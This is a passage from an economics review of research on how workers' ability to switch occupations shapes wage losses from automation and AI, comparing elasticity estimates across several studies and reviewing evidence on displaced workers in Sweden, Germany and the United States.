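Carpena and Galle conclude from the table that mobility declines with age and that moves within a group are typically easier than moves between groups. The decline with age is plausible for moves between routine and non-routine work, where the estimate for older workers is low and fairly precise. For moves within groups, the standard errors are too large to establish a decline. They are also too large to distinguish the estimates for the two kinds of move, except perhaps for workers over 46. For the youngest workers, the estimate is higher for moves between groups than for moves within them.

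The instruments are weak in the separate age groups, especially the middle one, so the standard errors understate how unreliable those estimates are. Carpena and Galle therefore run the regression in reverse, with income as the explanatory variable. This gives the same elasticities, and the instruments are then strong enough in two of the three age groups.

The routine and non-routine categories, like Fan's fixed groups, provide only weak evidence that similarity matters. Two categories may be too crude, since the non-routine group contains managers, mechanics and low-skill service workers.

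### From elasticities to pass-through

We can compare the studies by putting their elasticities into the one-market formula, σ/(σ + θ), but this requires a value for σ, which none of them estimates. Fan takes 1.34 from Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, as do Carpena and Galle. Böhm and colleagues start from a range of 1.81 to 2.10 in Burstein, Morales and Vogel's study of American wage inequality. Böhm and colleagues' instrument requires them to fix the ratio of θ to σ before the estimation. They set it at 2.3, then divide their estimate of θ by this ratio to get a σ of 2.1. Their estimate of θ changes little when they vary the ratio, but pass-through depends directly on the ratio.

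| Elasticity of supply | Pass-through if σ = 1.34 | Pass-through if σ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, single elasticity: 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Böhm and colleagues, average: 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Carpena and Galle, within groups: 5.27 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Carpena and Galle, between groups: 3.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Carpena and Galle, between groups, over 46: 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The German study, with its own σ of 2.1, implies that 50 per cent of a demand shock reaches the wage, compared with 30 per cent in Fan's simplest version. Raising Fan's σ from 1.34 to 2.1 increases the share from 30 to 40 per cent, which closes about half of the gap. Lowering the supply elasticity from 3.12 to 2.1 accounts for the rest.

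It is hard to say which σ is better. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller work with nine broad occupations, and Fan applies their value to 306 narrow ones. Employers can presumably replace a textile machine operator with a shoe machine operator more easily than they can replace factory workers with managers, which suggests a higher σ for narrow occupations. With a higher σ, Fan's pass-through would be above 0.30.

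Fan's elasticities and the German ones give nearly the same fall in the wage if we measure the shock by how many fewer workers employers want at the old wage, because σ + θ is almost the same in both. If employers want 40 per cent fewer operators, the wage falls by 9.0 per cent with Fan's values and 9.5 per cent with the German ones. Someone who starts from an estimate of how many workers a machine replaces can therefore use either set.

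The elasticities in the table are based on the number of workers. Measuring effective work instead, as Carpena and Galle's model does, raises pass-through for moves between groups by workers over 46 from 0.49 to 0.77 when σ is 1.34. The studies also cover different periods, from seven years in Carpena and Galle to 25 years in the German data, and responses within a single year are far smaller.

The first two rows of the table also differ in what happens to wages in other occupations. The German 2.1 is the response to a wage change in one occupation while all other wages stay the same. Fan's 3.12 comes from a period when automation also lowered wages in similar occupations, and the single-elasticity model ignores that similarity. Böhm and colleagues report an estimate more comparable with Fan's, which uses their instrument but leaves out wages in other occupations. In that estimate, a 1 per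 cent wage rise goes with an employment rise of about 0.9 per cent in the more elastic half of occupations and 0.6 per cent in the other half. On this basis German workers look much less mobile than American ones, and pass-through at a σ of 2.1 would be between 0.69 and 0.79. Career progression in the German wage measure may explain part of the difference between the countries. But the drop in the German elasticity from 2.1 to less than 1, within the same data, is mostly due to wages in similar occupations moving together.

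## Why does switching help less when similar occupations are hit together?

Pay in similar occupations moved together in Germany, and new technology could easily cause this. People move most easily into work that resembles what they already do, and a technology that replaces one skill affects many of the occupations that use that skill. A textile machine operator whose mill automates could soon learn to run machines in a shoe factory, but the shoe factory may be automating too. Fan's example for AI is a data analyst who could easily move into market research, where AI can do just as much of the work. Moving into management would help more, because AI can do less of that work. A shock is clustered if it hits several occupations at the same time and in the same direction, and workers switch easily between them.

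### Two similar occupations at once

In the four-occupation economy, market researchers and accountants do cognitive work and two groups of machine operators do manual work. If only market researchers' pay falls by 1 per cent, their number falls by 2.67 per cent, mostly because people become accountants. If accountants' pay also falls by 1 per cent, the number of market researchers falls by only 0.55 per cent. Workers are as able to move as before, but only the manual occupations have become more attractive relative to market research.

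If demand for both cognitive occupations falls by 10 per cent, their wages fall by 7.7 per cent and manual wages fall by 2.3 per cent. When only market researchers faced the same 10 per cent fall in demand, their wage fell by 5.0 per cent and their number by 6.7 per cent. When both occupations are hit, the number of market researchers falls by only 3.0 per cent.

The average wage falls by 5 per cent however much people switch, so switching can only narrow the wage gap between the pairs. Demand falls by 10 points more for cognitive work than for manual work, and wages end up 5.5 points apart, so 55 per cent of the relative shock stays in wages. If a shock instead lowers demand for market researchers by 10 per cent and raises it for accountants by 10 per cent, many market researchers become accountants. The 20-point gap in demand then leaves a wage gap of only 4.4 points, or 22 per cent of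 the relative shock.

| Shock and outcome | Moves equally easy (θ = 3.12) | Moves easier within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cognitive occupations lose 10%** | | |
| Cognitive wages | −6.5% | −7.7% |
| Manual wages | −3.5% | −2.3% |
| Cognitive employment | −4.7% | −3.0% |
| **Market researchers lose 10%, accountants gain 10%** | | |
| Market researchers' wage | −3.0% | −2.2% |
| Accountants' wage | +3.0% | +2.2% |
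| Market researchers' employment | −9.4% | −10.5% |

If all moves were equally easy, 30 per cent of the relative shock would reach wages in both cases. A model with a single elasticity therefore understates the wage effect when a shock hits similar occupations together, and overstates it when a shock hits some occupations but not similar ones.

### Splitting a shock into patterns

Most real shocks fall between these two cases. Fan splits each shock into a sum of patterns, each with its own supply elasticity.

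A pattern is a list of relative changes, one for each occupation, such as +1 for both cognitive occupations and −1 for both manual ones. When wages change in this particular pattern, employment changes in the same pattern, but 1.10 times as much. If cognitive pay rises by 1 per cent and manual pay falls by 1 per cent, the market researchers' row of the elasticity table Θ gives a rise in their number of 2.67 − 2.12 + 0.275 + 0.275, or 1.10 per cent. The number of accountants also rises by 1.10 per cent, and the number in each manual occupation falls by 1.10 per cent.

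Most patterns do not have this property. For example, if cognitive pay rises and manual pay stays the same, employment still changes in the manual occupations. A pattern that keeps its shape is an eigenvector of the table, and the factor that multiplies it is its eigenvalue, λ. Here λ is the supply elasticity for wage changes of that shape.

It is now easy to find the pass-through. Write u for the pattern, and suppose that a shock of shape u changes wages by p times u. The wage equation (I + Θ/σ) Δ ln w = Δd becomes

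p(1 + λ/σ) u = u

because Θ multiplies u by λ. So p = σ/(σ + λ). This is the one-market formula again, with the elasticity of the pattern in place of the elasticity of the occupation.

The four-occupation economy has four such patterns. In the first, all wages change equally, λ is zero and the shock passes through in full. In the second, wages in cognitive occupations rise relative to those in manual occupations, λ equals θ, or 1.10, and pass-through is 0.55. In the third, market researchers' wages change relative to accountants', and in the fourth, textile operators' wages change relative to shoe operators'. In both of these, λ is θ/(1 − ρ), or 4.78, and pass-through is 0.22.

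Any shock is a sum of these patterns. For example, a 10 per cent fall in demand for market researchers alone combines a 2.5 per cent fall for everyone, a 2.5 per cent fall for cognitive work with an equal rise for manual work, and a 5 per cent fall for market researchers with an equal rise for accountants. Multiplying each part by its pass-through and adding the results gives a fall in market researchers' wages of 2.5 + 0.55 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 5, or 5.0 per cent, as before.

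The usual measure of how much of a shock each pattern accounts for is its share of the variance, which here means the squared differences between each occupation's shock and the average. In this example, the cognitive–manual pattern accounts for a third of the variance and the pattern that separates market researchers from accountants accounts for two thirds.

### Skill distance between 306 occupations

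For real occupations, the elasticity table has 306 rows and 306 columns, or more than 93,000 entries. Fan derives them all from four estimated numbers (a single θ, plus a correlation ρ for each of three skills) and a set of skill weights for each occupation.

In this model, every worker has cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. For each skill, the worker draws a productivity in every occupation, and the draws for one skill are correlated across occupations. Someone whose cognitive skill makes them a good accountant would probably make a good market researcher too. In each occupation, workers rely on whichever skill makes them most productive there, and they then choose the occupation that suits them best overall. The correlation function becomes

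F = Σ<sub>s</sub> [Σ<sub>o</sub> (ω<sub>os</sub> x<sub>o</sub>)<sup>1/(1−ρ<sub>s</sub>)</sup>]<sup>1−ρ<sub>s</sub></sup>

where x<sub>o</sub> is A<sub>o</sub>w<sub>o</sub><sup>θ</sup>, as before, and ω<sub>os</sub> is the weight of skill s in occupation o. If every occupation used a single skill, its weights would be zeros and a one, and occupations would fall into separate groups like the pairs above.

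Let q<sub>os</sub> be the share of the people relying on skill s who work in occupation o, and Q<sub>s</sub> the share of all workers who rely on that skill. The cross-elasticity between occupations o and k is then

−Θ<sub>ok</sub> = θ [π<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>s</sub> (ρ<sub>s</sub>/(1 − ρ<sub>s</sub>)) q<sub>os</sub> q<sub>ks</sub> Q<sub>s</sub>/π<sub>o</sub>]

The first term depends only on the size of occupation k. The second term is large when the two occupations employ many people who rely on the same skill and when that skill transfers easily. For market researchers and accountants, q and Q are all one half and π is one quarter, so the formula gives 1.10 × (0.25 + 3.35 × 0.5), or 2.12, the figure used above.

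### Which tasks machines could do

Fan's measure of exposure to AI comes from the same exercise as the automation measure. ChatGPT also classified each of the 19,200 tasks, across 862 occupations, by whether generative AI such as ChatGPT could do it without a person. For economists, it rated explaining the effects of policies to the public as feasible for AI, but supervising research projects as feasible for neither AI nor ordinary machines. For sewing machine operators, it rated cutting material to specification as feasible for machines, and recording the quantities processed as feasible for either technology. Overall, it rated about 6,000 tasks, roughly a third, as feasible for AI and a similar number as feasible for ordinary machines.

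| Occupation | Cognitive weight | Manual weight | Interpersonal weight | Exposure to automation | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Economists | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Textile machine operators | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

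Across all occupations, exposure to automation rises with the manual content of the work and falls with its cognitive content, and exposure to AI does the reverse. Chief executives and electrical engineers are one exception. They have similar skill weights, but AI could do 28 per cent of chief executives' tasks and 71 per cent of electrical engineers'. In the model, engineers can therefore reduce their exposure to AI by moving into management, although in practice few of them could become chief executives.

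Some individual ratings are hard to believe, such as the rating that machines without AI can do nearly half of a practical nurse's tasks unaided. Fan checks the AI ratings against an earlier measure by Eloundou and colleagues and finds a correlation of 0.825, but that measure also relied partly on a language model, GPT-4, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The automation ratings have better support because they match earlier measures based on routine work and on patents, and because wages and employment later fell in the occupations with high ratings.

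### How clustered are automation and AI?

With 306 occupations, there are 306 patterns. One is an equal change for everybody, and the others have elasticities from about 1.8 to about 4.5. As in the small economy, the least elastic pattern contrasts highly cognitive occupations with highly manual ones. Its elasticity of about 1.8 is well above the θ of 1.10 because most real occupations mix skills, which gives people more ways to move between cognitive and manual work.

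Fan finds that this one pattern accounts for 23 per cent of the variance in exposure to automation and 44 per cent of the variance in exposure to AI. These are large shares for one pattern among hundreds, but the pattern still leaves most of the variance in exposure to automation unexplained.

Because men and women work in different occupations, the least elastic pattern accounts for 31 per cent of the variance of automation exposure for men and 10 per cent for women. For women, however, an appendix reports that 27 per cent falls on a pattern whose elasticity, 2.15, is only slightly higher. For AI exposure, the least elastic pattern accounts for 51 per cent of the variance for men and 34 per cent for women.

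Fan contrasts these results with those for two other shocks, Chinese import competition and population ageing, using measures from earlier work by David Autor and colleagues. Import competition affected many kinds of manufacturing occupations, from production workers to engineers and managers. Ageing shifted what people buy, for instance towards health care. The table also shows the pass-through that each elasticity implies when σ is 1.34.

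| Elasticity of the pattern, λ | Pass-through | Share of variance on patterns of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.9 | 0.41 | Automation 23%, AI 44% |
| 2.1 | 0.39 | Chinese imports 34% |
| Above 2.5 | Below 0.35 | A substantial part for ageing |
| About 4.5 | 0.23 | – |

Fan concludes that trade and ageing left workers with ways to adjust that automation and AI remove. The figures support this for ageing but hardly for trade. The largest component of the trade shock, a third of the total, falls on a pattern with a pass-through of 0.39, compared with 0.41 for the least elastic pattern. That component is nearly as hard to escape as the most clustered part of automation, so trade and automation differ only in degree.

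The comparison is also uneven because the trade and ageing figures describe changes in demand, while for automation and AI, Fan assumes that exposure is proportional to the change in wages and infers the change in demand from that. Wage changes always look more clustered than the demand shocks behind them, because switching smooths out differences between similar occupations more than between dissimilar ones. When demand fell for market researchers alone, the cognitive–manual pattern accounted for a third of the variance of the shock but three quarters of the variance of the resulting wage changes.

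Fan explains how to convert wage changes into the demand shock (by multiplying each pattern in the wage changes by 1 + λ/σ) but reports only the shares for exposure. As a rough guide, if all the remaining variance were on patterns with an elasticity of 3, the 23 per cent for automation would become about 14 per cent of the variance of the demand shock, and the 44 per cent for AI would become about 30 per cent. AI would still be strongly clustered, but automation much less so.

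### Pass-through by occupation

The decomposition describes a shock as a whole, but Fan also calculates pass-through for each occupation. This is the occupation's wage change divided by its demand shock, with both measured relative to the general level. Fan gets the wage change by multiplying the occupation's exposure by the estimated wage effect of automation up to 2010. Fan then uses the model to predict the change in employment, and infers the demand shock that would produce both changes.

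| | Single elasticity | Automation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass-through | 0.30 | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| Range across occupations | None | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Wage fall from a 30% shock, at the mean | 9.0% | 10.6% | 11.0% |

Differences in pass-through between occupations matter more than the averages, which are close to the simple model. A 30 per cent shock lowers the relative wage by 6 per cent where pass-through is 0.20 and by 15 per cent where it is 0.50. In production and transport, the occupations most exposed to automation, pass-through is 0.40 to 0.45, so the same shock lowers the relative wage by 12 to 13.5 per cent.

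The simple model does well on average partly because its elasticity of 3.12 was estimated from the automation period, so it already reflects any clustering in that period's shocks. Keeping the skill-distance model and changing the shock is a better test of clustering. If the share of textile machine operators relying on each skill matched the occupation's skill weights, their own elasticity would be about 3.5, and a shock to them alone would have a pass-through of 0.28. With similar occupations automating too, pass-through is 0.40 or more for most production work.

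Some of the occupational figures are higher than any single pattern could produce, since even an elasticity of 1.8 gives a pass-through of only 0.43. They can be this high because an occupation's wage also reflects shocks to similar occupations. Suppose demand falls by 10 per cent for market researchers and 5 per cent for accountants. Accountants' demand is then 1.25 points below the average, but their wage is 1.5 points below it because market researchers are moving in. By this measure, their pass-through is above 100 per cent. Wages in an occupation with a high figure may therefore have fallen mainly because of shocks to similar occupations.

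For AI, pass-through is highest in the least exposed occupations, at 0.40 to 0.45, compared with around 0.35 in the most exposed. Relative wages rise in the least exposed occupations, and few workers move in to hold them down because displaced cognitive workers cannot easily switch to manual or interpersonal work. Fan calls these occupations complementary to AI, but the data show only that AI can do few of their tasks.

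Fan has no estimate of how AI affects wages, and assumes that each point of AI exposure lowers pay by as much as a point of automation exposure did. This assumption determines the size of the predicted wage losses. For small shocks it doesn't affect pass-through, because doubling every wage change also doubles the demand shocks that would explain it.

The important assumption for pass-through is that AI lowers relative demand in every occupation in proportion to its exposure. In Carpena and Galle's model, however, better machines raise demand in an occupation if its product becomes cheaper and sales grow enough. If AI raised demand for accountants and lowered it for market researchers, both occupations would be highly exposed, but switching would be best able to absorb this kind of shock. Fan also used ChatGPT to rate exposure, so the ratings reflect what seemed possible at the time. If AI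 takes over more manual work as well, exposure will be less concentrated in cognitive occupations.

### Fixed groups of occupations

The argument that clustering matters depends on how similarity is measured. The table uses Fan's estimates for fixed groups to calculate pass-through for a shock to a whole group and for a shock that favours one occupation over another within it.

| Grouping | Whole group | Within the group |
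|---|---|---|
| **By sector** | 0.33 | |
| Low-skill services | | 0.27 |
| High-skill services | | 0.33 |
| Manufacturing | | 0.33 |
| **By main skill** | 0.40 | |
| Cognitive | | 0.31 |
| Manual | | 0.40 |
| Interpersonal | | 0.26 |

Clustering makes no difference in manufacturing and manual work, where automation is concentrated. The estimated correlation within those groups is zero, so textile operators are no more likely to become shoe operators than to enter any other occupation of the same size. Clustering matters in the cognitive and interpersonal groups, but much less than in the four-occupation economy, where the figures were 0.55 and 0.22.

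Fan's objection that most occupations mix skills applies here. A financial analyst's work, for example, is about 75 per cent cognitive and 20 per cent interpersonal. It is also implausible that machine operators can move into all other work equally easily. But without the fixed groups, the evidence for strong clustering effects in American data comes largely from one way of measuring skills. Carpena and Galle's estimates for workers over 46 give some independent support. Their elasticities imply a pass-through of 0.49 for a shock to all routine occupations and 0.32 for one that favours some routine occupations over others.

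### Clustered shocks in West Germany

Böhm and colleagues judge how similar occupations are from the moves that workers made between 1975 and 1984, which avoids the problem of measuring skills. They find that occupations that exchanged workers, or recruited from the same places, had similar demand shocks between 1985 and 2010.

Similar wage changes on their own are poor evidence that similar occupations were hit together, because switching spreads wage changes between them even when demand falls in only one. Böhm and colleagues therefore calculate the demand shocks. In their model, as in the one used here, the demand shock equals the wage change plus the employment change divided by σ. If market researchers leave for accounting, accountants' wages fall but their number rises, so the two terms cancel out. The calculation does not use the supply elasticities, so the correlation between similar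 occupations' shocks does not come from the pattern of mobility built into the model. It does depend on their σ of 2.1. Their wage measure also includes career progression, so if similar occupations have similar careers, the occupations' demand shocks will look more alike than they were.

They then use the shocks and elasticities to break down the employment changes in 120 occupations. Demand shocks alone, in a model where supply is equally elastic in every occupation, explain 64 per cent of the variation. Adding supply shocks raises this to 86 per cent, and adding the real differences in elasticities instead raises it to 85 per cent. With both, the model explains all of the variation, but only because they define supply shocks as whatever is left over. Differences in how easily people could move between occupations therefore mattered about as much as changes in how many people wanted to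 enter them.

Comparing the real economy with a hypothetical one isolates the effect of clustering. In the hypothetical one, each occupation keeps its own elasticity and the same shocks, but workers who leave spread across the other occupations in proportion to those occupations' size. An occupation whose employment grew one percentage point faster would then have had wage growth 0.37 points faster. The actual figure is 0.45, about a fifth higher. Wages changed more and employment less than they would have if the occupations workers could easily move to had been a cross-section of the whole economy.

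Motor vehicle drivers and assistants show how much demand in similar occupations matters. Demand for motor vehicle drivers fell, as did demand in the most similar occupations, including railway engine drivers and operators of transport equipment. Motor vehicle drivers had few better occupations to switch to, so their wages fell sharply while their share of employment hardly changed. Demand for assistants rose while demand in similar occupations fell. As workers moved in from those occupations, employment of assistants grew strongly and their wages hardly rose.

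Böhm and colleagues describe the drivers' experience as the more typical one. *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025), a summary by IZA, the research institute that published the study, presents this as a finding that automation tends to hit similar jobs at the same time. But the historical estimates cover every change in demand over 25 years, including changes due to trade and to what people buy, and do not show how much of the clustering came from technology.

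## How much of the loss do workers recover by moving?

When demand for motor vehicle drivers fell in West Germany, drivers' wages fell sharply. Those who stayed in the occupation bore the full fall. Others moved to occupations where pay had held up better, so they lost less. Some may have lost their jobs and ended up earning less than those still driving. The fall in an occupation's wage can therefore overstate or understate the average loss of the people who started in it.

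### What a move is worth

In a model where people leave only if they want to, switching can only reduce the loss. The part they recover is the mobility gain. Fan calculates it from the elasticities in the table Θ and the wage changes. Let g<sub>ok</sub> be the gap between the wage changes in occupations k and o. If pay falls by 5 per cent in o and by 3 per cent in k, the gap is 2 points. The share of people in o who move to k is

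μ<sub>ok</sub> = |Θ<sub>ok</sub>| g<sub>ok</sub>

and each of them avoids a loss of g<sub>ok</sub>. Adding up over all the occupations where wages did better than in o gives

Mobility gain<sub>o</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> μ<sub>ok</sub> g<sub>ok</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> |Θ<sub>ok</sub>| g<sub>ok</sub><sup>2</sup>

The gap is squared because doubling it makes twice as many people move and doubles what each of them gains. Small shocks therefore leave workers with almost the whole loss, however mobile they are.

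In the four-occupation economy, a 10 per cent fall in demand for market researchers lowered their pay by 5.0 per cent, accountants' pay by 2.8 per cent and machine operators' pay by 1.1 per cent. About 4.6 per cent of market researchers became accountants, whose pay fell by 2.2 points less, and 1.06 per cent moved to each manual occupation, where pay fell by 3.8 points less. The mobility gain was 0.046 × 2.2 + 2 × 0.0106 × 3.8, or 0.18 points, so people who began as market researchers lost 4.8 per cent on average instead of 5.0.

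| Fall in demand | Fall in market researchers' wage | Share who leave | Mobility gain | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market researchers only, 10% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 0.18 points | 3.7% |
| Market researchers only, 20% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 0.73 points | 7.3% |
| Market researchers only, 30% | 14.9% | 20.2% | 1.64 points | 11.0% |
| Both cognitive occupations, 30% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 1.49 points | 6.4% |

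In the last row, accountants lose as much as market researchers, so becoming an accountant no longer helps market researchers. The wage loss is more than 50% larger than in the row above, but the gain from mobility is smaller.

Fan's formula overstates the gain because it treats everyone who moves as if they had been undecided between the two occupations before the shock, and so gained the full gap. Most movers would have needed some extra pay to switch. Someone who would have needed 2.1 per cent more to become an accountant will switch when the gap reaches 2.2 points, but will be only 0.1 points better off than if they had stayed. After a small shock, movers' gains are spread evenly from almost nothing to the whole gap, so the average gain is half the gap. The correct gain in the first row is 0.09 points, or just under 2 per cent of the loss.

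### A wage fall of 40 log points

Automation caused much larger wage changes than these. In occupations whose relative wage fell by 40 log points (about 33 per cent), Fan estimates that workers recovered 20 per cent of the loss by switching, which reduced their average loss to 32 log points (about 27 per cent). With a single elasticity of 3.12 for all moves, they would have recovered 30 per cent. If AI lowered an occupation's wage by the same 40 log points, workers would recover about 27 per cent of the loss. Fan attributes the difference between automation and AI to the fact that cognitive skill transfers more easily between occupations.

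Even the 30 per cent recovery seems low for such a large shock. With an elasticity of 3.12, the share of workers who stay in a small occupation after its pay falls by g relative to all others is e<sup>−3.12g</sup>. If pay falls by 40 log points, 29 per cent would stay and 71 per cent would leave, so by Fan's method the recovery would be 71 per cent of the loss. The 30 per cent figure is probably lower because Fan measures wage falls against occupations that machines cannot do at all, and few occupations are like that. If the typical alternative had itself lost 17 log points, the gap would be 23 points, 51 per cent would leave, and the recovery would be 0.51 × 23 = 11.8 points, or 30 per cent of the 40-point loss.

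These estimates also assume that each mover gains the full gap. In the example with a gap of 23 points, using movers' actual gains lowers the recovery from 11.8 points to 6.6, which is about 16 per cent of the loss. Reducing the other estimates in the same proportion gives roughly 11 per cent for automation and 15 per cent for AI.

The AI estimate depends heavily on Fan's assumption that AI exposure lowers wages as much as automation exposure did, because people recover a larger share of a larger loss. If the effect were half as large, workers would recover something like 15 per cent of the loss on Fan's counting, instead of 27. (Fan's dynamic model, in which people can move again in later years, gives larger gains.)

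### What happened to people in declining occupations

Fan derives the mobility gain from a model, without observing how much any actual mover gained. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, instead followed individual workers for decades, using records for the whole Swedish population. They identified people whose 1985 occupations later shrank and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013.

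Edin and colleagues identified declining occupations using American government handbooks, which describe how employment in each occupation changed, why, and what forecasters had expected. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by at least 25 per cent. They then compared Swedes in these occupations with others of the same gender, age, education, income and region. Within these comparisons, the two groups also had similar test scores, similar parents and similar earnings before 1985.

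People who started in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less over the whole period than similar people in other occupations. They earned only about 2 per cent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Real wages in Sweden grew considerably over the period, so most of these people became better off despite these relative losses.

The losses of 2 to 5 per cent in the Swedish records are much smaller than a fall of 40 log points, but they are compatible with Fan's estimates. Employment grew by 20 to 40 log points less in the declining occupations than in others. With a supply elasticity of 3.12, this implies that relative wages had fallen by 6 to 13 log points by the end of the period. If wages fell steadily, the average fall over the period was about half that, or 3 to 6 log points. This is close to the recorded losses even without any gain from moving, so a modest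 average loss is weak evidence that workers recovered much by changing occupation.

Losses also varied widely among workers. Those in the bottom third of their occupation's earnings in 1985 lost 8 to 11 per cent. This contradicts the basic Roy model, which predicts that the lowest earners lose less than the highest earners. Edin and colleagues explain the prediction with typists and cashiers. The worst typists would earn even less as cashiers, or they would have chosen that job, but they earn so little as typists that they cannot lose much by switching. The best typists are usually not also the best cashiers, so they have more to lose when typists' pay falls.

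The opposite happened in Sweden, which suggests that moving had costs that the basic model leaves out. Edin and colleagues reproduce the Swedish pattern by assuming that people who are good at the new occupation find work there faster, and that some workers lose their jobs before they choose to leave. The records support this, since unemployment accounts for about a third of the employment that people lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Workers who were middle-aged in 1985 also retired slightly earlier.

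Age mattered more for American telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross linked women in the 1920 and 1930 censuses to their records ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow those who changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that mechanised their exchanges with operators in other cities, and compared both groups with nearby working women of similar age and family situation.

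Operators in mechanised cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators ten years later. The effect is small partly because most women left the job within ten years anyway. Among those over 25, who were the most likely to have stayed, the effect was 12 to 14 points. These older women were about 7 points less likely to have any job, so leaving work accounts for more than half of their displacement. Operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Few moved to the most similar job, running a private switchboard for another kind of business.

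The 5 per cent figure compares typical pay in the women's occupations, because the census did not record earnings until 1940. It also leaves out the women who stopped working. A smaller survey by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

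Not every study finds that particular groups lose much more than others. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to measure which American workers were exposed to labour-saving technology. They find that this technology lowered earnings for blue-collar and white-collar workers of all ages, whether they earned more or less than their peers. When technology instead makes workers more productive, they find that total pay in the affected groups rises, mainly because employment rises. New entrants earn more, but the effects on existing workers are mixed.

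### Did switchers do better than stayers?

In the United States, men who left routine jobs had faster wage growth than those who stayed. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes 2019) finds that this was true over the long run even for men who moved to less skilled manual work. We can't infer from this comparison what the stayers would have gained by moving, because people leave when they have a good alternative, and many stayers may have had nowhere better to go.

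In *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, Cortes (2016) followed workers in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, and found that ability strongly affected who left routine jobs and where they went. The least able of those who left tended to enter manual work. Cortes also found that the wage premium in routine occupations fell significantly. This helps explain why a move to manual work could pay off in the long run, because staying meant working in an occupation whose pay was falling behind.

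A better comparison sorts workers by the alternatives they had, whether or not they moved. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) does this with Swedish records, using machine learning to estimate how much better off each worker is in their current occupation than in their best alternative. In a Roy model, this advantage determines who leaves. Generalists are workers with a small advantage, and specialists are those with a large one.

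Generalists were more likely than specialists to leave routine work, and their wages grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Specialists in routine work mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly than those of generalists or of specialists in other work. Workers with good alternatives therefore seem to have escaped most of the loss. The specialists may still have been right to stay, since moving might have left them worse off.

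The results are very different for people who lose their jobs. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in American workers' earnings after job loss to technological change. They measure technological change by the increase in the share of an occupation's online job adverts that ask for computer or software skills between 2007 and 2017. In a summary of the research with the same title, they report that people who lost jobs in the occupations with the largest increases had the largest falls in earnings, and that those who then switched occupation account for this result.

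In that study, switchers did worse because they lacked the new skills their old occupation now required and had to accept lower-paid work where their existing skills were enough. Ek's generalists could keep their jobs until they found something better. Edin and colleagues show that a single model can produce both results. Without job loss, workers switch only if it makes them better off than staying, so switchers lose no more than stayers. When some workers lose their jobs, switchers can lose more than stayers.

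Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) shows that the exposed occupations' share of employment barely changed and that their average earnings grew faster than those in other occupations. But workers laid off from the exposed occupations lost more than laid-off workers elsewhere, so occupational wages alone don't show how the technology affected the people in these jobs. A preliminary German study of plant closures, Ivanov's *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be* (2024), also finds larger losses for people whose occupation's tasks had changed more since they entered it.

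### Jobs that pay more than the alternatives

The models so far assume competitive labour markets, in which a worker who is undecided between two jobs loses nothing by taking either one. But some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, for example because a union negotiated the wage, a licence keeps others out, or the employer pays extra to discourage slacking. Economists call this premium a rent. Employers have no reason to hire everyone who wants such a job, so there are always some people who cannot get one.

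Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation tends to first eliminate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because expensive workers are the most profitable to replace. Suppose a mill has to pay operators 20 dollars an hour, although they could earn only 17 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for 18 dollars. The mill saves 2 dollars an hour by buying the machine. If it could have paid operators 17 dollars, it would have kept them.

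Each operator now earns 17 dollars an hour instead of 20, a loss of 15 per cent, even if they found the new job the next day and wages elsewhere did not change. Moving more easily between jobs would not recover this loss, because the 20-dollar job was better than any other open to them. The country also loses a dollar an hour for each operator, because it spends 18 dollars on machinery to free a worker whose time is worth 17 elsewhere.

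Acemoglu and Restrepo find evidence of this in American wages from 1980 to 2016. In demographic groups more exposed to automation, pay fell most in the middle and upper part of the group's wage distribution, where they would expect to find people with premiums. Exposed groups also moved out of jobs that appear to pay premiums. They conclude that lost premiums explain 20 to 25 per cent of the fall in exposed groups' relative wages due to automation.

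In their full model, automation explains 60 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Of this, 44 percentage points come from ordinary competition and 16 from lost premiums. They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent, but the loss of high-premium jobs left it 0.7 per cent lower overall.

The size of the premiums is hard to establish. A worker who earns more than others of the same age, gender and education may do so because of a skill that the data do not record. If the skill is useful only in that job, the worker loses the extra pay on leaving, just as with a premium. But the job was not overpaid, and replacing the worker would not reduce productivity in the way Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

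In *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury studied Americans who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Their hourly wages fell sharply and recovered slowly if at all, but the loss of a premium specific to the old employer explains only a small part of this. That makes it less likely that displaced workers lose mainly because they had worked for generous firms. It doesn't rule out Acemoglu and Restrepo's mechanism, since a premium can belong to a whole occupation or industry, and most people who lose their jobs in a recession don't lose them to machines.

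### Retraining, and for which jobs

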